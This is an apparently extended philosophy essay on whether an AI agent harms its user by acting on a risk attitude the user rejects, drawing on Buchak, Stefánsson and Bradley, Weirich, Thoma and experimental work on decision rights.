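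The circle arises because the method ignores the size of each harm and changes the baseline at every step. Richens and colleagues' penalised score avoids the circle as long as the default stays fixed, since each option then gets a single number. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to drop counterfactual comparisons and use an "interventionist" definition, on which an option is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard option.

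This produces a consistent ranking but gives odd results for a cautious saver. If the safe option is the standard, the gamble is harmless even when it loses, because its expected utility is 120 and the safe option's is 110. If the gamble is the standard, an agent that switches the user to the safe option harms them. Replacing expected utility with the user's risk-weighted expected utility reverses both results, since the gamble is then worth 90. The definition would fit this user better, but only because it now includes the user's own risk function.

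## The intrinsic account: harm as being subjected to risks one rejects

Putting the user's risk function into a definition of harm changes which gambles count as harmful, so a defender of the intrinsic account has to explain why a person's attitude to risk should affect how well off they are. Losing 50 is clearly bad for someone, but it is harder to see what is bad about a gamble that pays 180. The user's distress at learning of the gamble can't be the answer, because it is a result of the gamble, and the instrumental account can count it like any other loss. *What it means for an event to harm* presents a distinction drawn by Ben Bradley between things that are harmful because of what they lead to, such as smoking, and things that are harmful in themselves, such as pain. On the intrinsic account, a rejected gamble has to be more like pain than like smoking.

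### Preferences about risk

The most direct argument starts from a theory of well-being. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, distinguishes two views of how preferences relate to well-being. On the constitutive view, a person's well-being consists in having their preferences satisfied. On the evidential view, what people want can differ from what is good for them, but their preferences are still good evidence of it because people are usually the best judges of their own interests. Makins extends both views from outcomes to risks. If a patient prefers less risky treatments, that preference makes such treatments good for the patient on the constitutive view, and is evidence that they are likely to be good on the evidential view.

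Makins uses this to argue that doctors should defer to their patients' risk attitudes, but the constitutive view also supports an argument about harm. The user in the savings example prefers a sure 110 to the gamble. If satisfying that preference is part of the user's well-being, an agent that gambles makes the user worse off in that respect, even if it wins, because the user preferred not to gamble at all. As Bowen points out, the argument also works on mixed theories of well-being, where an unsatisfied desire is only one of the things that can be bad for a person.

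The evidential view can't support the same conclusion. In Makins's main example, a doctor doesn't know whether a patient has a mostly harmless condition or a disabling disease. The treatment cures the disease but does nothing for the harmless condition, and it has unpleasant side effects. Suppose a cautious patient would want the treatment, the doctor withholds it, and the condition turns out to be the harmless one. Before anyone knew this, the patient's preference was evidence that treatment was the better option. Once we know that the patient avoided the side effects and lost nothing, we no longer need the preference as a guide. Similarly, a user's earlier preference for 110 is poor evidence that they are worse off with 180. A supporter of the evidential view could say that the preference is evidence of something else that was bad about the gamble, but would then have to say what.

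So the defender needs the constitutive view, and also needs the user to value certain chances for their own sake. Thoma explains in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that if the lucky patient who lost no years of life valued certain chances in this way, the doctor deprived them of those chances, whatever happened afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether risk attitudes involve valuing chances for their own sake.

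### Wanting safety for its own sake

Some unsatisfied preferences don't seem to make a person worse off. In one of Bowen's examples, someone wants a slice of cherry pie without knowing that they have become severely allergic to cherries. Cases like this lead many philosophers to count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if they knew the relevant facts. But a user who knew how the coin would land would not be objecting to a risk. They would want the gamble if they knew it would pay 180, and would object to a certain loss if they knew it would pay 60. John Oberdiek has argued that there is no risk from this fully informed point of view, and therefore no harm of being at risk.

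Bowen has a good reply on the defender's behalf. Suppose the cherry allergy causes a reaction only half the time. A person can then know about the allergy and the odds without knowing whether this slice will cause a reaction, and so still face a risk. This is also the natural standpoint for judging an AI agent's choice, because the agent had to choose before the outcome was settled.

Bowen's own objection is harder to answer. He borrows an example from Chris Heathwood in which Dan wants it to snow so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan never goes skiing. He got the snow he wanted, but it did him no good because he wanted it only for the skiing. Similarly, if I need a ladder to reach an apple, I will want both, but getting both makes my life no better than if I had picked the apple from a low branch. Bowen concludes that only desires for things wanted for their own sake count towards well-being.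 The desire not to be at risk seems to come from the desire not to suffer the harm. If so, frustrating the desire not to be at risk does no damage when the harm never comes.

On this view, the lucky user in the savings example has not been harmed, since by stipulation they care only about the money. A defender of the intrinsic account has to look for people who care about more than money.

Bowen shows how unusual such people would be by imagining Bloggs, who would be compensated so well for an injury that she doesn't mind whether she suffers it. If she still wanted to avoid the risk, and not because risks make her anxious, her desire would look very odd. But a defender can answer that security might be valuable for its own sake and still matter only when there is something to lose. Loyalty may be similar, since it seems valuable in itself but matters little to someone with no friends. Bloggs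 has nothing to lose, so we can learn little from her case about a saver who could lose a great deal.

Some users will also not want anyone to bet with their savings, even when they can't lose anything. Suppose the developer absorbs all gains and losses, so that the user receives exactly 110 however the coin lands, but the agent still puts the user's money on the coin. Someone who cares only about money should be indifferent between this arrangement and the safe option, but a person whose religion forbids gambling may still object. Their desire is the clearest example of one that a winning bet would frustrate. A risk function doesn't represent this desire, because r(p) weights the chances of doing better, and here the user can't do better or worse than 110.

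Bowen allows that some people may want not to be at risk for its own sake, but he thinks it would be strange if the same exposure harmed them and not others. This matters to him because he is asking whether harm explains why imposing risks is morally important in general. The intrinsic account of AI agents can make a less general claim. If well-being depends on what people want, the same event will often be bad for one person and not for another. But developers then couldn't assume that every unwanted gamble does this kind of harm.

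### Caution as part of who someone is

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that risk attitudes may be a central part of how people see themselves as agents, in which case acting against them would be alienating even when it brought good results. This argument from identity doesn't require a desire about gambles. Thoma mentions two ways to develop it. Risk attitudes might be character traits important to a person's identity, or, as Murray and Buchak have proposed, they might be more like plans or resolutions about how to weigh better and worse possibilities.

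Suppose someone paid off their mortgage early, keeps a year's salary in cash and has turned down several chances to invest in friends' businesses. An agent then bets their savings and wins. They have more money, but the way they got it doesn't fit how they have lived. Peter Railton, whom Bowen quotes, holds that what is valuable for a person must be connected with what they would find "in some degree compelling or attractive". This saver may well find the money attractive without finding the life of someone who makes such bets attractive.

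But people have many settled ways of choosing that don't matter in this way. Thoma imagines a shopper who always takes the left-hand one of two equally good heads of lettuce. Nobody would think it disrespectful to buy this person the one on the right. Makins makes a similar point about medicine. Patients may decide quickly or agonise, write lists of pros and cons or trust their instincts, but we don't expect doctors to imitate any of this.

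A risk attitude could be as important as a vocation or as trivial as the lettuce habit, and the risk function doesn't show which. Two users may both have r(p) = p², one because they grew up in a family that lost everything and the other without ever having thought about it. The argument from identity is strong for the first user and weak for the second, but an agent that knew only their choices between gambles would treat them alike.

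Even people who identify with their caution may not want an agent to share it. Thoma, crediting a conversation with Ittay Nissan-Rozen, notes that a cautious person might like somebody more daring to act for them. People sometimes choose a lawyer for this reason. A bold move by such a lawyer needn't alienate the client, who can regard it as the lawyer's way of doing things. An agent's bet alienates the user only if the user sees it as in some sense their own act.

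### Acting in someone's name

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that this is how we treat the acts of representatives. A tool only has to produce a good result, but a representative also communicates the client's views, and other people attribute the representative's actions to the client. Attorneys and personal assistants are representatives in this sense, but doctors and travel agents aren't. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that a representative has a special duty to portray the client faithfully, and that an AI assistant that sends e-mails and arranges meetings would fail in this duty if its attitude to risk were very different from the user's.

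Clatterbuck and colleagues also draw on Sven Nyholm's view that an AI system's actions are often joint actions with a human. A user can take some credit when an assistant arranges a successful dinner, but can justifiably disown an e-mail full of insults that are completely out of character for the user. They think a user may also be able to disown actions "far riskier or more cautious than the user can identify with."

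Suppose a cautious user wants to buy a flat and would happily pay the asking price. Their agent makes a low final offer that will probably lose them the flat. The seller accepts and the user saves money, but the seller now wrongly believes that the user would rather lose the flat than pay the asking price. On this argument, the false portrayal itself harms the user, and it would be just as false if the seller admired them for it.

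This argument covers fewer cases than the argument from preferences. It applies only when other people treat the agent's choices as a statement about the user, and usually nobody treats the trades in a private investment account that way. It also requires a large mismatch between the agent's choices and the user's attitude to risk. In the savings example, many sensible people would take the gamble, so a user might be able to identify with it even though they would have chosen differently. And a seller who knew that the offer came from software running on its default settings would have little reason to draw conclusions about the buyer. A developer might therefore prevent this kind of harm by having the agent disclose what it is, without making it more cautious.

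Part of the harm may also be instrumental. A person with a reputation for recklessness can lose business, and the instrumental account counts that loss. That leaves false portrayals that have no bad consequences for the person portrayed. A politician whose spokesperson invents a popular opinion for them has a complaint even if their poll numbers rise, but this may be because the spokesperson had no right to invent it, not because the politician is worse off.

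Clatterbuck and colleagues add that representation may require the right kind of causal link between the user's attitudes and the agent's. An off-the-shelf agent might have the same risk function as its user by coincidence. On the intrinsic account as they word it, this agent would not harm its user, because it would act on a risk function the user accepts. But it would not represent the user any more than a stranger with the same opinions would.

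### Harm that nobody notices

Suppose the agent gambles and wins, and the user never finds out how it made the money. They assume the markets did well. Could the gamble still have harmed them?

If well-being depends only on how a person's life feels, exposure to a risk couldn't harm someone who never learns of it. But many people think that someone whose partner deceives them for years is worse off even if they never find out, and the constitutive view explains why. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whatever they believe. Zhou's doctoral thesis, *Harm and risks of harm*, applies this to risk and argues that, if well-being depends on desires, exposure to an unwanted risk can by itself harm people, even if they don't know about it.

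Rowe objects in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that a risk can't interfere with the victim's interests. It plainly can if a person's interests include having their desires about risk satisfied. The dispute is then about whether interests include this, which doesn't depend on whether the victim noticed anything. Stefánsson's example of Beth, who has an undiscovered heart condition, supports the intrinsic account less than it may seem to, because whatever is bad about her condition would be bad even if she didn't mind risks at all.

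The arguments from identity and representation are weaker when the user never finds out about the risk. If alienation is a feeling, such a user never has it. A defender has to say that people can be alienated from part of their lives without knowing it, which makes sense for the saver whose whole life has been cautious but seems strained for a single trade. A user can be misrepresented without knowing it, but if nobody else sees the trade either, the agent hasn't misrepresented them to anyone.

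### Whose life the preference is about

People have preferences about all sorts of things, including football matches on other continents and the health of strangers. If every unsatisfied preference were a harm, people would be harmed all day by events that have nothing to do with them, and allowing unnoticed harms makes this problem worse. Supporters of the constitutive view therefore need a limit, and a natural one is that the preference has to be about the person's own life.

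A preference about what happens to one's own retirement savings passes this test, but a preference that the neighbours invest more carefully doesn't. It is less clear whether preferences about how software reasons pass. A user might want their agent to use a cautious risk function, just as a customer might want their bank to use a particular accounting system. If the choice of risk function never affects what happens to the user's money, it is hard to see that choice as part of the user's life.

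Some preferences about risk also conflict. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who dislikes risk in short-term investments, and so prefers certificates of deposit to stocks, but who also dislikes the risk of having too little money at retirement. Safe investments satisfy the first preference and may frustrate the second. On the constitutive view, an adviser may therefore be unable to avoid making this client worse off in some respect. It is then more useful for a developer to ask which choice frustrates the client's preferences least than whether a choice frustrates any of them.

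### When the agent makes the same choice

Read literally, the intrinsic account is about the function that the agent acts on. An agent can act on a different function from the user's and still choose the same option. Suppose the gamble in the savings example instead pays 150 or 60 with equal chances, while the safe option still pays 110. The gamble's average payoff is now 105, so a risk-neutral agent takes the 110. The user, with r(p) = p², would take it too. The table shows the same calculation for two higher payoffs.

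| Higher payoff (the lower is always 60) | Gamble's value to the agent | Gamble's value to the user | Agent chooses | User would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 105 | 82.5 | 110 | 110 |
| 180 | 120 | 90 | gamble | 110 |
| 280 | 170 | 115 | gamble | gamble |

The agent and the user choose differently only when the higher payoff is between 160 and 260. But in every row the agent acts on a risk function the user rejects, so on the literal account it harms the user in every case.

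This is very hard to believe about the first row. The user has the 110 they wanted and never faced a risk. None of the three arguments explains what would be wrong here. The agent has not frustrated any of the user's preferences, unless the user has one about the agent's internal calculations. The choice fits the user's cautious life, and anyone who judged the user's character by it would judge correctly.

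The reverse case is just as awkward for the literal account. Suppose an agent has exactly the user's risk function but wrongly believes that the chance of getting 180 is 70%. It values the gamble at 60 + 0.49 × 120, or 118.8, and takes it. The agent acted on a risk function the user accepts, so on the literal account there is no intrinsic harm, even though the user would have refused the gamble at the true odds.

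A defender should therefore give up the literal wording and say that an agent harms its user when it chooses an option that the user, given their attitude to risk, would reject in favour of another available one. Clatterbuck and colleagues come close to this in a footnote, where they suggest that a developer might take the more minimal approach of calibrating an agent to predict what the user would not do and preventing it from doing those things. In the first and third rows of the table, a risk-neutral agent does nothing that such a safeguard would block.

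The revised account also covers agents that are too cautious. A risk-inclined user with r(p) = √p values the 180/60 gamble at about 145. An agent that takes the 110 deprives this user of a chance they wanted, even though it exposes them to no danger. The arguments from preferences and from identity apply to this user as much as to the cautious one.

One reason to keep the literal wording is that an agent that makes the right choice at 150 would make the wrong one at 180, so the user's safety depends on which gambles come up. Seth Lazar has argued that people are better off simply because others are well disposed towards them, and one might say the same of an agent disposed to respect its user's caution. Bowen replies that it is unclear how other people's dispositions affect a person's well-being unless that person has a valuable relationship with them. Few users have such a relationship with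 an investment agent. An agent's disposition to gamble is better understood as a reason to expect rejected gambles later, and developers should care about it for that reason.

### Worse off in one respect

Even the revised account seems to imply that a user with 180 has been harmed, although most people would happily swap places with them. This is much less odd if the user is harmed in only one respect. Bowen counts an event as a harm only if it leaves a person worse off all things considered. By that standard, the lucky user has been harmed only if their objection to the gamble outweighs the extra 70. But Rabenberg, in *Harm*, thinks that the ordinary word "harm" refers to events that are bad for a person in themselves and in at least one respect. The intrinsic account requires only a harm of that kind, which the extra 70 may outweigh.

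Comparing the lucky user with someone who took the safe option mixes the harm with the benefit of 70. Bowen's cherry pie example offers a better comparison. Two people eat the pie and have the same allergic reaction, but only one of them wanted the pie. The one who didn't want it is worse off. Likewise, suppose two users both end up with 180 after the same gamble, but one was happy for the agent to take it and the other would have refused. If the second user is worse off in any respect, it can only be because they would have refused the gamble. Some readers will feel that the second user has missed out on something, and others will see no difference. The disagreement between the two accounts is easiest to see here because the money no longer affects the answer.

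The historical baseline, which Zhou's thesis also defends, is too lenient here as well. If a cautious user's money was already in the gamble and the agent leaves it there, this baseline implies that the agent has done no harm, because the user faces the same unwanted risk as before. Comparing the agent's choice with the one the user would have made avoids this result.

### How large the harm is

If the harm is only in one respect, a developer needs to know how much weight to give it. The standard way for economists to put a money value on unwanted risks uses a gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person values exactly as much as the gamble. For the cautious user in the savings example, it is 90, which is 20 less than the safe 110.

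Harrison and Ng (2016), in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, use this idea to work out whether insurance benefits the people who buy it. In a laboratory experiment, they estimated each participant's risk preferences from one task, then separately offered the participant insurance policies with known chances of loss. They used the estimated preferences to calculate the guaranteed sum each policy was worth to that person, and compared it with the premium to see how much the person gained or gave up by buying or refusing. Participants gave up a striking amount of expected benefit through mistaken decisions. The rate at which people bought insurance was a misleading guide to how much it benefited them, though researchers often use that rate as a sign of insurance's value.

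The method would suit AI agents because a developer could estimate a user's risk function from one set of choices and use it to value the agent's later decisions. As Harrison and Ng note, the approach also works for people who don't maximise expected utility. It doesn't treat a user's acceptance of a decision as proof that the decision was good for them, an inference Harrison and Ng reject for insurance because it would make a harmful purchase impossible by definition. The method also agrees with the revised version of the intrinsic account. When the agent takes the 110 over the 150/60 gamble, the shortfall is zero. When it takes the 110 for the user with r(p) = √p, the shortfall is about 35.

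But the 20 measures only how strongly the user prefers the safe option, not why, so it doesn't measure an intrinsic harm. The gamble pays 10 more than the safe option on average, and the user marks it down by 30 because of the risk, which leaves it 20 below the safe option. The 30 isn't necessarily the badness of being at risk. A user who cares only about money, and is cautious because they think caution is the best way to secure enough of it, has exactly the same certainty equivalent as one who values security for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues say it makes no mathematical difference whether we include the attitude to risk in the utilities or keep it separate.

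A certainty equivalent may not show which prospect is better for the user. Thoma reports a proposal by Nebel and Buchak that when reasonable risk attitudes rank two gambles differently, there is no fact about which is better for a person, whatever that person's own attitude. If the proposal is right, a certainty equivalent measures how far the agent has departed from the user's preferences, not how much worse off the agent has made them.

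Adding the 20 to an actual loss also creates a problem. Bowen imagines two people, one with a 50% chance of an electric shock and the other with a 25% chance, who both get the shock. If risk is itself a harm and grows with probability, the first person has suffered more harm in total, but they seem to have suffered equally. The same problem arises with savings. Suppose one cautious user has a 50% chance of winning 180 and another has a 60% chance, and both end up with 60. The shortfalls before the toss were 20 and 6.8. Adding these to the loss of 50 gives total harms of 70 and 56.8, even though both users are now in the same financial position.

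Claire Finkelstein answers that the loss absorbs the harm of the risk once the loss occurs, so both totals would be 50. But Bowen argues that the loss must then have added a different amount of harm for each user, 30 for one and 43.2 for the other, even though both lost the same sum.

A defender of the intrinsic account could avoid this by denying that the harm depends on the odds. Someone who objects to betting as such may mind a bet at 60% just as much as a bet at 50%, though they may mind more if the agent bets their whole pension. The guarantee described earlier lets us measure this objection separately from any fear of ending up with 60. The user will receive 110 however the coin lands, so the amount they would give up to keep their money out of the bet, say 5, measures their objection to betting itself. A user who cares only about money would pay nothing, but a user who values security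 for its own sake might also pay nothing, since the guarantee has already made them secure.

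## Whether an attitude to risk is an end or a means

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two people, Nate and Kate, who are each planning dinner. Both think that a new restaurant that takes no reservations is more than twice as good as a mediocre one that does, and that they have an even chance of getting a table at the new one. Nate tries the new restaurant and Kate books the mediocre one. They may want the same thing, a good dinner, and have different strategies for getting it, or Kate may also value a reliable booking, in which case they don't want quite the same thing.

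If Kate's AI agent sent her to the new restaurant and she got a table, she would have lost something only if she valued the reliable booking for its own sake. The intrinsic account is much easier to defend if cautious people usually value reliability for its own sake, but philosophers who study risk attitudes disagree about whether they do.

### Caution as a strategy

Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs*, an article drawn largely from the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, treats decision theory as a theory of how to take suitable means to one's ends. Buchak thinks, contrary to the orthodox view, that a person who knows how much they value each outcome, and how likely each action is to produce it, still has something left to decide. Two people who value money equally and agree about the odds may pursue it differently, one by taking a small chance of a very high payoff and the other by taking a high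 chance of a moderate one. Buchak says that they differ in how they structure the realisation of their aims, and the risk function measures this difference.

This makes a risk function different from both a belief and a desire. We try to make our beliefs fit the world and the world fit our desires, but Buchak holds that we do neither with a risk function. The cautious user in the savings example, with r(p) = p², wants money and thinks that securing a decent minimum is a better way to pursue it than making a large sum possible. They don't believe that the coin is likely to land badly, and on this view they don't want less risk for its own sake.

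The Allais choices show what this reasoning is like. In one pair, a certain million competes with a gamble that has a 1% chance of paying nothing. Buchak imagines a chooser who notices that the sure option has a far higher minimum, and takes it for that reason. In the other pair, both options will probably pay nothing, so the minimum is the same and the chooser goes for the larger prize. Buchak shows that a person can have both preferences only if

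r(0.11) − r(0.10) < 1 − r(0.99)

With r(p) = p², the left side is 0.0021 and the right side is 0.0199. Raising a prize's chance from 99% to 100% therefore has more than nine times as much weight as raising it from 10% to 11%. This weighting doesn't require the chooser to care about anything except money.

### Caution as a desire about chances

Buchak's main critics agree that the declining value of each extra dollar can't fully explain caution. Suppose a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever their wealth is below $300,000. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that if the declining value of money explained this, the same person with $290,000 would have to turn down an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so something else must help explain why people turn down the small bets.

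Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, argue that an attitude to risk is a desire. Take a person who values every dollar equally but prefers a sure $5 to an even chance of $10. This person wants a world in which they hold the $5, so they refuse bets and hedge the risks they already face. Buchak distinguishes desires as the attitudes we try to make the world fit. Stefánsson and Bradley conclude that cautious people have desires about how chances are distributed, as well as for money and other goods.

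The argument gives good reason to think cautious people want safer prospects. It gives less reason to think they want these prospects for their own sake, because people also pursue things they want only as means, such as the ladder in Bowen's example. Buchak could accept that cautious people want safe prospects but say they want them as ways of getting money.

Better evidence comes from people whose attitude to risk depends on what is at stake. Stefánsson and Bradley mention a professional gambler who in the casino cares only about his average winnings but is extremely careful with his health. This is a little easier to explain if he has one attitude to chances of money and another to chances of illness than if he has a single general strategy for pursuing his aims, though a sensible strategy might be more careful with some goods than with others.

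To model such desires, Stefánsson and Bradley let people assign value to chances as well as to outcomes. A half-chance of $100 doesn't have to be worth half as much as $100. In the savings example, the gamble guarantees 60 and adds a half-chance of 120 more. If the cautious user values that half-chance a quarter as much as the 120 itself, the gamble is worth 60 + 30 = 90, the same as under Buchak's formula. In the Allais choices, the same kind of person cares more about cutting the risk of getting nothing from 1% to zero than from 90% to 89%.

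This approach can also explain a preference that Buchak's theory can't. Most people would pay more to bet on a coin they know to be fair than on a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, without knowing which. They are equally confident of winning either bet, so Buchak's formula gives both bets the same value. For Stefánsson and Bradley, the fair coin gives a 50% chance of the prize, while the trick coin gives either certainty or no chance. A person who values a 50% chance more than the average of the values of certainty and no chance will prefer the fair coin.

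But this explanation doesn't work for the cautious user in the savings example. That user values a half-chance of the prize at a quarter of the prize's value. The trick coin gives either certainty or no chance, which averages to half the prize's value, so the user should prefer it, whereas most people prefer the fair coin. Stefánsson and Bradley can reconcile caution with the usual preference only for people who value extra money less as they get more of it, which the savings example rules out. They therefore have trouble explaining someone who values each extra amount of money equally and is still cautious, the kind of person Buchak's theory describes most simply.

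### Risk as a cost

In *Rational responses to risks* (2020), Weirich distinguishes the risk that is a chance of a bad event, such as losing one's savings, from the risk that is the volatility of an act's possible results. A person can dislike volatility in itself, and Weirich argues in *Risk as a Consequence* (2016) that a full evaluation of an option should include its risk among its consequences. One then subtracts an amount for the risk from the ordinary expected utility of the option's other results. The gamble in the savings example has an expected utility of 120, and the cautious user subtracts 30 for their dislike of the risk, which again gives 90.

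Thoma notes that Weirich accepts different degrees of aversion to risk as rational but doesn't accept a liking for it. That is awkward for the intrinsic account, which is also supposed to cover users who like risk and whose agents are too cautious.

In the Allais choices, suppose again that the utility of one million is 1 and that of five million is 2. In the first pair, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.09, against 1 for the certain million. In the second pair, the chance of five million has an expected utility of 0.20, against 0.11 for the chance of one million. The riskier option is ahead by 0.09 both times. A person with the usual preferences must deduct more than 0.09 for risk from the gamble in the first pair, where the alternative is safe. In the second pair, where both options are risky, the difference between the two deductions must be less than 0.09.

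Whether this works depends on the measure of risk. If the person deducts a fixed amount for each unit of variance, no rate produces both preferences, because the chance of five million has a much higher variance than the chance of one million. If they deduct a fixed fraction of the standard deviation, a fraction of about 0.3 produces both. This doesn't refute Weirich's view, which doesn't require either measure. But saying that a user dislikes risk doesn't fully describe what they value unless we also specify what sort of risk they dislike.

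| View | What the cautious user values | Why the gamble is worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Buchak | Money | The chance of 120 more gets a weight of one quarter |
| Stefánsson and Bradley | Money and chances of money | A half-chance of 120 more is worth only 30 |
| Weirich | Money and the absence of risk | An average of 120, minus 30 for the risk |

All three views give the same answer when the user compares the gamble with a sure sum, so an agent that watches the user make such choices can't tell which view is true of them. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, rewrites Buchak's formula in a way that brings this out. Each outcome gets a correction factor, which is 1.5 for the 60 and 0.5 for the 180:

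½ × 1.5 × 60 + ½ × 0.5 × 180 = 90

We can apply the factors to the probabilities, as Buchak does, so that the bad outcome has a weight of three quarters. The arithmetic is the same if we apply them to the utilities instead, but then the user values the outcomes differently because they come from a gamble. Winning 180 is worth only 90 to the user, which might be true of someone who hates gambling. But ending up with 60 is also worth 90, and it would be very strange for such a person to value 60 more because they had lost a bet, so only Buchak's reading gives a believable description of this user.

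### What the lucky user has lost

The views differ more clearly once the coin has landed. Stefánsson and Bradley discuss chance neutrality, the principle that once you know whether you got something, you shouldn't also care what chance you had of getting it. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, they showed that the orthodox treatment of lotteries amounts to assuming this principle. They deny that rationality requires it. They argue that if being rational means having consistent attitudes, it can't require us not to care about chances, because whether to care about them is a question about what to value.

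A user who accepts chance neutrality is no worse off for a gamble that won. A user who rejects it may have a complaint, depending on exactly what they dislike. In Stefánsson and Bradley's framework, a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of the value of taking it and winning and the value of taking it and losing. The cautious user values the gamble at 90, although 180 and 60 average 120, so their dislike of the gamble must lower the value of winning, losing, or both. The table shows some of the possibilities.

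| What the user dislikes | Value of winning 180 | Value of losing and keeping 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having been gambled with | 150 | 30 | 90 |
| Having lost an avoidable gamble | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Having money won by gambling | 120 | 60 | 90 |

A user who dislikes that the agent gambled on their behalf, or who thinks gambling winnings are tainted, loses something even when the agent wins. Such a user is still better off overall than with the safe 110. But a user who can't bear to lose money they could have kept has no complaint about a winning bet. Many cautious people may be like this, including those who would regret ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million.

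The intrinsic account needs more than the claim that risk attitudes are ends. To show that a lucky gamble harmed someone, a defender must also show that the gamble frustrated the person's desire about risk even though it paid off. Weirich's view gives the simplest support for this, because a dislike of volatility applies to the act of gambling however it turns out. Stefánsson and Bradley's framework allows for such harm but doesn't guarantee it.

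### Thoma's argument about deference

Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* uses the disagreement about risk attitudes to decide when we should defer to them. In the medical case described earlier, a cautious patient would accept a certain loss of two years to avoid a 10% chance of losing eighteen. Thoma stipulates that the patient values each year equally and that the person choosing for the patient agrees about the value of the years and the odds, so the two can disagree only about risk.

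Intuition doesn't settle whether we must defer to the patient's attitude to risk. Buchak finds it intuitive that we must. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves, because the chooser has to answer for what happens. Thoma replies that if the chooser's feelings of responsibility count, the choice is no longer made purely on the patient's behalf. And if the chooser may decide which risk attitude to use, it is unclear why they may be more cautious than the patient but not bolder. A developer might like Bovens's argument, since the company would have to answer for users its agent had ruined, but the extra caution would then be partly for the company's benefit.

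Thoma's own approach starts with choices that involve no risk. One reason for a doctor to respect a patient's preference for a quiet life over a busy one is the patient's good, and both the constitutive and the evidential views of well-being support this reason. Another is autonomy, the idea that people are entitled to have their own judgements followed in their own affairs. In public policy, there is also the idea that a state should stay neutral between different conceptions of a good life.

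If risk attitudes are ends, all of these reasons easily extend to them. A patient who values the certainty of losing only two years is like a patient who values a quiet life, and a doctor who respects the preference for a quiet life should also respect the preference for certainty.

If risk attitudes are means, the patient's good gives a doctor no reason to defer to them. A doctor who picks the risky treatment for a cautious patient is still trying, in a reasonable way, to save years of life, which is what the patient wants. Autonomy might still be a reason to defer, but only if a person's way of pursuing their ends matters enough morally. Thoma's example of the shopper who habitually takes the left-hand lettuce shows that it doesn't always matter.

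The lettuce case has limited force, though, because the shopper thinks the two lettuces are equally good and uses the habit only to break a tie, whereas a cautious patient doesn't think the two treatments are equally good. A closer comparison is a passenger who always leaves for the airport two hours early. One day a friend drives them and leaves one hour early, which is also reasonable, and they catch the flight. The passenger only ever wanted to catch the flight, and in that sense has lost nothing. But they could still sensibly complain that they would rather have left earlier, while the shopper would have no sensible complaint about getting the other lettuce. This suggests that autonomy can give us some reason to follow a person's choice of means, at least when they have a real preference about it and following it is little trouble for us.

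Even so, the passenger seems to be complaining more about being ignored than about being left worse off. Thoma's argument therefore supports the instrumental account of harm, even if we ought to defer to people's attitudes to risk for some other reason.

### Positions in between

Some philosophers try to give risk attitudes more importance than a choice of means without making them ends. In *Risk and motivation* (2019), Murray and Buchak argue that a person's desires and reasons don't settle what to do in most everyday decisions, because the person still has to decide how to trade off the possibility of a good result against that of a bad one. They think risk attitudes are best understood as intentions, or policies that people adopt to govern themselves. On this view, being cautious with savings is like having resolved never to borrow money.

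Thoma doubts that the pressure people feel to keep their own resolutions extends to someone acting on their behalf. If the point of that pressure is self-government, it is hard to see why it should govern anyone else. This seems right for a doctor choosing for an unconscious patient, but it is less convincing for an agent that acts in the user's name and with the user's money. Someone who has resolved never to borrow would reasonably expect their agent not to take out a loan for them, because the debt would be theirs. If the agent did it anyway and the loan turned out to be profitable, overriding the user's decision would seem more like a wrong than a harm.

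Thoma finds another suggestion in Buchak's work on medical research, that a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are in their interest. The certain loss of two years would be in a cautious patient's interest but not in a risk-neutral patient's, although both value years of life in the same way. This would explain how a gamble can be bad for a person who cares only about outcomes. But it concerns being subjected to the gamble, not the result, so it supports the claim that the gamble harms the person *ex ante* without showing that any harm remains *ex post*.

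On Nebel and Buchak's proposal, there is no fact about which gamble is better for a person when reasonable risk attitudes disagree. Suppose that all reasonable attitudes lie between r(p) = p and r(p) = p². Then, in the savings example, there is no fact about which option is better for the user whenever the higher payoff is between 160 and 260, the range in which a risk-neutral agent and the cautious user would choose differently. If r(p) = p³ is also reasonable, the range extends up to 460.

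On this proposal, an agent can override its user's caution in many cases without doing anything that is worse for them. That is a serious problem for the intrinsic account. But the proposal also implies that a user who firmly prefers the 110 after careful thought is mistaken if they believe it is better for them. Anyone who thinks people's preferences help determine what is good for them will find that hard to accept.

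### Paying to keep a decision

Experiments can show whether people value something, though not whether they ought to. Economists have looked for things that people value about a choice apart from what they earn by it, and the best-studied is control.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had people act as a boss who needs a task done. The boss could choose the task and the effort to put into it, or delegate both choices to a subordinate with different preferences while setting a minimum level of effort. The experiment measured how good delegation had to be before the boss would accept it. The same people also valued the gambles over money that the two arrangements amounted to, with no boss or subordinate involved. If people cared only about the money, they would be willing to delegate as soon as they valued the two gambles equally. A large majority required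 the gamble from delegating to be worth more than the other, and gave up some expected earnings to keep control.

*The Control Premium*, by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), describes a simpler test. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Betting on themselves 56.4% of the time would have maximized their expected earnings, given the beliefs they reported separately, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

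These results are good evidence that many people value deciding for themselves, but they provide very little evidence about risk attitudes because of how the experiments were designed. Bartling and colleagues compared gambles that participants had already valued according to their own risk attitudes, so that those attitudes would not affect the comparison. In the quiz, cautious and bold people should both bet on whoever is more likely to answer correctly, as long as the prize is the same. Participants paid to be in charge of a gamble, and some accepted worse odds to do so. Someone who wanted safety for its own sake would have had a reason to give up control for better odds.

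### Choosing for other people

If most people thought that we must defer to others' risk attitudes, we might expect them, when deciding for someone else, to follow their best guess about what that person would choose. Polman and Wu's 2020 meta-analysis, which Thoma discusses, found that people's predictions of what others would decide had little to do with what they decided for them. They didn't apply any other rule consistently either, and were more cautious for others than for themselves in some settings but less cautious elsewhere.

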